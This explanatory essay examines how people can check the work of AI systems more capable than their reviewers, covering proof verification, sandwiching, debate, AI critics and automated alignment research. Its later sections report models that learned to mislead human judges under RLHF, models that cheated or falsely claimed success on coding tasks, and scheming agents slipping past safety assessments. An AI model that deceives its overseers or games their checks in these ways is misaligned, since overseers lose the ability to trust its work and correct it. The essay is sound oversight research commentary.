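How an overseer should interpret a disagreement between an agent and an expert therefore depends on how accurate the agent is. Suppose 5% of the experts' solutions are wrong, and an agent that errs independently of them is right 98% of the time. The agent is right and the expert wrong on 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of problems, the reverse is true on 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, and both are wrong on 0.1%. If two wrong answers never match, a checker would find that only the expert was wrong in 4.9 / 6.9, or 71%, of disagreements. For an agent that is right only 54% of the time,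 about the score of one of the weaker agents, the share falls to about 6%.

So a reviewer who objects to a strong author's work should often recheck their own calculation. But an overseer can't simply defer to an agent that earned its reputation on calculations like these, because the agent may do worse on other work or may be trying to mislead.

Rechecking disagreements also can't reveal mistakes that the agent and the expert share. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. After the final runs, the researchers discovered that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, so the answer key had to allow for different choices.

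### What made checking possible

| Means of checking | Case | What the checkers did | What could still be wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short certificate | Jacobian counterexample | Computed one determinant and substituted three points | An explanation of why the map works |
| Many expert hours | Unit distance disproof | Followed an argument of a few pages | An error that all the experts missed |
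| Many expert hours | Kepler conjecture, first review | Checked many steps over four years | Any step they did not check |
| Mechanical checker | Kepler conjecture, formal proof; Fourier transform | Ran the software and read the formal statement | A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one |
| Recomputation | TheoPhysEval | Redid calculations when answers differed | A mistake shared by the agent and the expert |

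Certificates and mechanical checkers are the most promising methods when the author is much more capable than the reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't need to be able to do the author's work or even follow all of it. The other two methods require somebody to understand the argument or do the calculation, and both become harder as authors improve. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about a set of ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged that without expert review it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct.

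All of these are crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success. Most empirical papers have no comparable test. A proof assistant could confirm that a trial's average follows from its spreadsheet, but not that the patients existed. Repeating the trial would be the closest equivalent to recomputation, but it could take years, and a different result might reflect different patients rather than an error in the first study. Other questions, such as whether a research direction is promising, are fuzzy because they depend on judgement, and reasonable experts may disagree.

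Even in theoretical physics, a calculation with a definite answer comes late in the work. Chandra and colleagues note that researchers must first construct a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations. Even a perfect check of the final calculation would not reveal a poor choice in an earlier step.

The cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because the problems were famous and the results held up. Fame also attracted reviewers whom an ordinary paper would never get. Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show all the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

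In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a formal proof, and Maier traces the withdrawals to a sign error. The three are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this counts only the errors that someone had noticed by then.

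Specialists could get a better estimate by choosing manuscripts at random from those without formal proofs and trying to formalise each one. If other mathematicians had first reviewed the same manuscripts in the usual way, the results would also show how many errors those reviewers missed.

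## Experiments and arguments on judging a more capable AI

Few AI outputs will get the attention that nine mathematicians gave to the unit distance proof. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments in which ordinary people judge a system that has more knowledge than they do, or access to more text. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how often the judges are wrong. Most experiments used models far weaker than current ones, so their exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

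### People with an unreliable assistant

In a common design called "sandwiching", researchers choose a task on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers later check those answers against experts' judgments or an answer key.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with a chat assistant. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge they lacked. The other group was short of time, with five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

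| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did about ten percentage points better than the assistant alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Some asked it whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies in its answers. Others asked it for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

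The experiment was small, with four people on each task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues also dropped a fifth person from each task for scoring too high without help (84% and 89%). Excluding them makes sense for a study of non-experts, but it removed people whom the assistant might not have helped.

The assistant also made people too confident about the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the four assisted people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

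Voting added 8.8 points on the exam questions when people worked alone, but only 2.6 when they all used the assistant. The assistant may have given several of them the same false facts, much as two reviewers can repeat a mistake from one AI report. On the stories, voting helped more with the assistant than without it, perhaps because people could check its claims against the text. Both patterns are tentative because there were so few participants.

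Sandwiching needs a reliable source of correct answers, which is becoming harder to find. In the physics tests described earlier, the agent's answers revealed mistakes in the experts' solutions.

### Debate before a less informed judge

Someone questioning a single AI assistant has to think of every objection themselves. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method should favour the truth if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

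*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people playing the experts, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI debaters.

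| Experiment | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% |

Debate did not help in the second row, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong one, compared with 60% when a person argued alone for a wrong one. Khan and colleagues made their AI advisers more convincing by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive.

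In the same experiments, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When judges heard from only a single adviser, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. An author under peer review is more like the single adviser, because nobody with equal knowledge of the work argues the other side.

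When judges had a single human adviser, about half of their mistakes occurred because the adviser was dishonest and the judges never got the key evidence out of them. In debates, the most common cause of mistakes (46%) was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence. These figures come from only about 25 mistakes in each condition. Judges in Khan's experiment who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the arguments.

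The judges had some idea of when they might be wrong. In Khan's debates without questions, judges were at least 75% confident in about 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Since 88% of all verdicts were right, the less confident ones must have been right about 77% of the time. A developer could send those less confident verdicts for further checking.

In both experiments, the judges lacked only access to the story, which any of them could have understood. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the plot. Quotations would help much less in a dispute about a method the judge didn't understand.

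In experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could also win by using ambiguous language or by making long arguments whose flaws were hard to find, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Theorists have since proposed a form of debate meant to avoid the problem of long arguments with hidden flaws, and AISI lists testing it with people as an open task.

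*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested debate on disputed facts instead of fiction, and debate again led to better judgements than a single adviser did. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and AI judges given human-like personas were right up to 78.5% of the time. People were the better judges in Khan's experiment, but they may no longer be the best judges of a debate, even when the question is about the real world.

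### AI critics

An AI critic lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on short summaries of texts. People who saw a model's criticisms reported about 50% more flaws than people who did not. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to find, and people found these flaws 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of reported flaws to be valid in both groups, so the extra reports were not just false alarms.

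Saunders and colleagues found signs that a model could sometimes classify an answer as flawed without being able to write a criticism that explained why. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. AI critics still caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did, even though the people planting the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic would sometimes miss.

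McAleese and colleagues thought the critic did better than people mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. They considered gaps in people's knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs lesser reasons. If they are right, the critic's largest advantage was thoroughness, which helps most when reviewers already have the knowledge they need.

The critics also invented more bugs than people did. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than people without help. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, if that person can tell which objections are wrong.

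Human raters had called a large set of ChatGPT's answers "flawless". When a critic found fault with one of these answers, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that there was a serious problem. Second raters without a critic gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Comparing the two figures directly overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged. If it flagged one answer in four, it would have led people to problems in 6% of all the answers, the same share that second raters found without it.

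### When training rewards approval

The experiments with debaters and critics did not use the judges' verdicts to train the system being judged. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards a model for winning approval. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two versions of the reward, one based on people's ratings of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they based the reward on tests that imitated the simple ones people tend to write.

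People then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
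| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that judges caught fell from 59% to 35% in the first row, and from 70% to 52% for programs. With the first reward, judges were wrong about 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, since each question had only two options.

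Carelessness does not explain the change, because judges used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer testing programs from the trained model. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judge wrote.

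Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. The reward for programs made this outcome likely, because a program had to pass only the two simplest tests. But the trained model's faulty programs also passed new tests that people wrote later. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models misled people far less often.

The models had seven billion parameters, and the judges had little time. A current model would answer many more of the questions correctly, but it might also give more convincing arguments for its remaining wrong answers. The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors harder to spot, but not how large the effect would be today.

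### AI systems that do alignment research

Leike hoped that AI systems would do alignment research and people would check it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue that this research could contain serious errors that reviewers miss, even if the systems are not trying to sabotage it. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies whether the next is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

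Such an assessment involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is often wrong. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as whether a picture contains a bus. It is much harder to decide what a laboratory honesty test implies about how a more capable system will behave in the world.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. One is that training puts pressure on AIs to win approval. If training removes the errors that reviewers notice, the remaining errors will tend to be ones they miss. Wen's experiment is direct evidence for this on simpler tasks.

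Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes, which reviewers could miss. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. This concern is plausible because the planted-error trials suggested that reviewers mostly find faults they already have in mind, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

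Correlated work is another concern. Copies of one agent share their training and may share an assumption that no reviewer questions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming. Ten studies each give a reassuring result 90% of the time if it is safe and 50% of the time if it is scheming. If the studies err independently, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.07%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that makes them reassuring whatever the truth. The chance of scheming is then

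0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) / [0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰)] ≈ 5.7%

That is about 80 times higher, although the ten results are the same.

The volume of AI research makes such links harder to trace and pressures reviewers to hurry. Finally, a solution for very advanced systems might depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all. This reason is the most speculative because it concerns systems that may not exist yet.

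Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models already produce misleading work, citing tests by the models' developers on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their paper makes a well-reasoned prediction, but it doesn't compare how many errors reviewers miss in AI-made and human research.

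They also doubt that debate, or breaking a question into smaller ones, will solve the problem. Some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is, will still be hard to judge. Someone must then combine the answers, which are probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

### Judging the process as well as the output

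Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He mainly considers AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, and at first assumes they are not scheming. People don't need to be able to check a superintelligence's work at that stage.

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, a reader can try to follow the physics or ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one so consistent, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be weak evidence.

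For an AI system, examining the process means learning how its behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks they can't. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of its goals.

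Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate some alignment research about as well as research in biology or physics, because experiments test its claims. Evaluation is easiest when success means improving a number. For example, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten categories of alignment failure, and improved the scores in all ten without making the models less capable.

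Conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers matter or planning an overall strategy, is harder to judge because nobody can test it before having to rely on it. Carlsmith admits that people have a weak record of judging such work. He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them.

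Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both think that combining the evidence into a safety assessment requires judgement that experiments can't replace. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of this for an AI system at the level of a top researcher. Bowkis et al. reply that even routine experiments involve many judgement calls, and that success on an easier task is reassuring only if researchers know that it carries over to the harder one. They can't check this directly if they can't evaluate the harder task.

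A result from Wen's study supports their caution. A method that reads a model's internal activity had detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The method did little better than chance on Wen's model, which had learned to mislead people without researchers intending it. Testing a method on deliberately trained deception can therefore overstate how well it detects deception that arises by accident. Even so, Carlsmith's proposal makes sense for experiments whose results people can repeat, and these could make up a large part of the work.

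### How far the comparison with peer review holds

Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and spend a few hours on a paper. A developer can pay specialists to spend weeks on one important result, which makes oversight easier. More money may not help with a large volume of work, however. Suppose agents produce 10,000 pieces of research and people can study 500, chosen at random. If 5% contain serious errors, the sample will include about 25 of them, and a reviewer who detects 30% of such errors will find seven or eight, enough to show that something is wrong. But if the safety of a system depends on one particular error, the chance that it is both sampled and detected is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%.

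Peer review looks safer than oversight of AI because other researchers may find the errors that reviewers miss, even years later. Bowkis and colleagues credit this later correction with much of science's progress. Carlsmith's optimism about judging experimental work also relies on the record of whole fields rather than the performance of individual reviewers. That record is less reassuring if a developer acts on a safety assessment before anyone can correct it and causes an irreversible disaster. The difference matters much less for ordinary code, which a developer can repair after it fails.

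Developers can make up for some of this by rerunning the work. Journal reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, but a developer with the code and data can often do so in hours or days. This gives AI oversight an advantage over peer review, because the checker has access to more of the work and can find some errors sooner. Rerunning will reveal invented results and many careless mistakes. But a badly designed test produces the same misleading result each time, so someone still has to examine the design.

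Questioning an AI system also helps, though perhaps only a little. A developer can ask a model the same question in a hundred fresh conversations, as Bowman's participants did on a small scale, whereas an author may answer reviewers only once or twice and can remember earlier answers and stay consistent with them. But Khan's judges gained nothing from asking questions, and AISI still lists finding the best questions as an open problem.

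Unlimited sampling can help or hurt, depending on how the developer uses it. If a model makes different careless mistakes each time, comparing several answers will expose them. If the model learned a falsehood in training, its answers may all repeat it. A developer who generates 16 answers and keeps the most convincing one is selecting for persuasiveness, which made judges less accurate when Khan's advisers argued alone.

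The greatest disadvantage for AI oversight is that training may optimise a system against its judge. Researchers adapt to their reviewers too, but under far less pressure. Developers can reduce the pressure by rewarding correct answers where they have a reliable test, and by keeping some judges' verdicts out of training. Some pressure remains, because discarding every model that those judges reject still selects for models the judges approve of.

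Developers can also measure their reviewers far more often than journals do. They can plant new errors every week, include sound work to count false alarms, and stop relying on a type of review when its detection rate falls. But planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that training has made hard to see.

Editors and AI developers are more evenly matched in what they know about the author. An editor can usually assume that researchers want their results to be true and fear for their reputations, although the fraud cases show that this assumption can be wrong. Developers have less reason to assume good faith from an AI system, but they can observe its behaviour in thousands of situations, which no editor could do with a person. That evidence is useful only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

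Human authors also differ from each other more than copies of one model do. Separate laboratories that reach the same conclusion have often used different equipment and assumptions, so ten agreeing papers from them are stronger evidence than ten from copies of one agent. Using a mix of models would probably help only a little, as with AI reviewers.

The experiments on peer review give the least guidance about arguments that no person can understand. Even with the Kepler proof, the referees' main obstacle was its length, and its author could explain every idea in it. Work whose ideas no available reviewer could understand would pose a new problem, unless it came with a proof or a test that people could check without understanding how the author found it.
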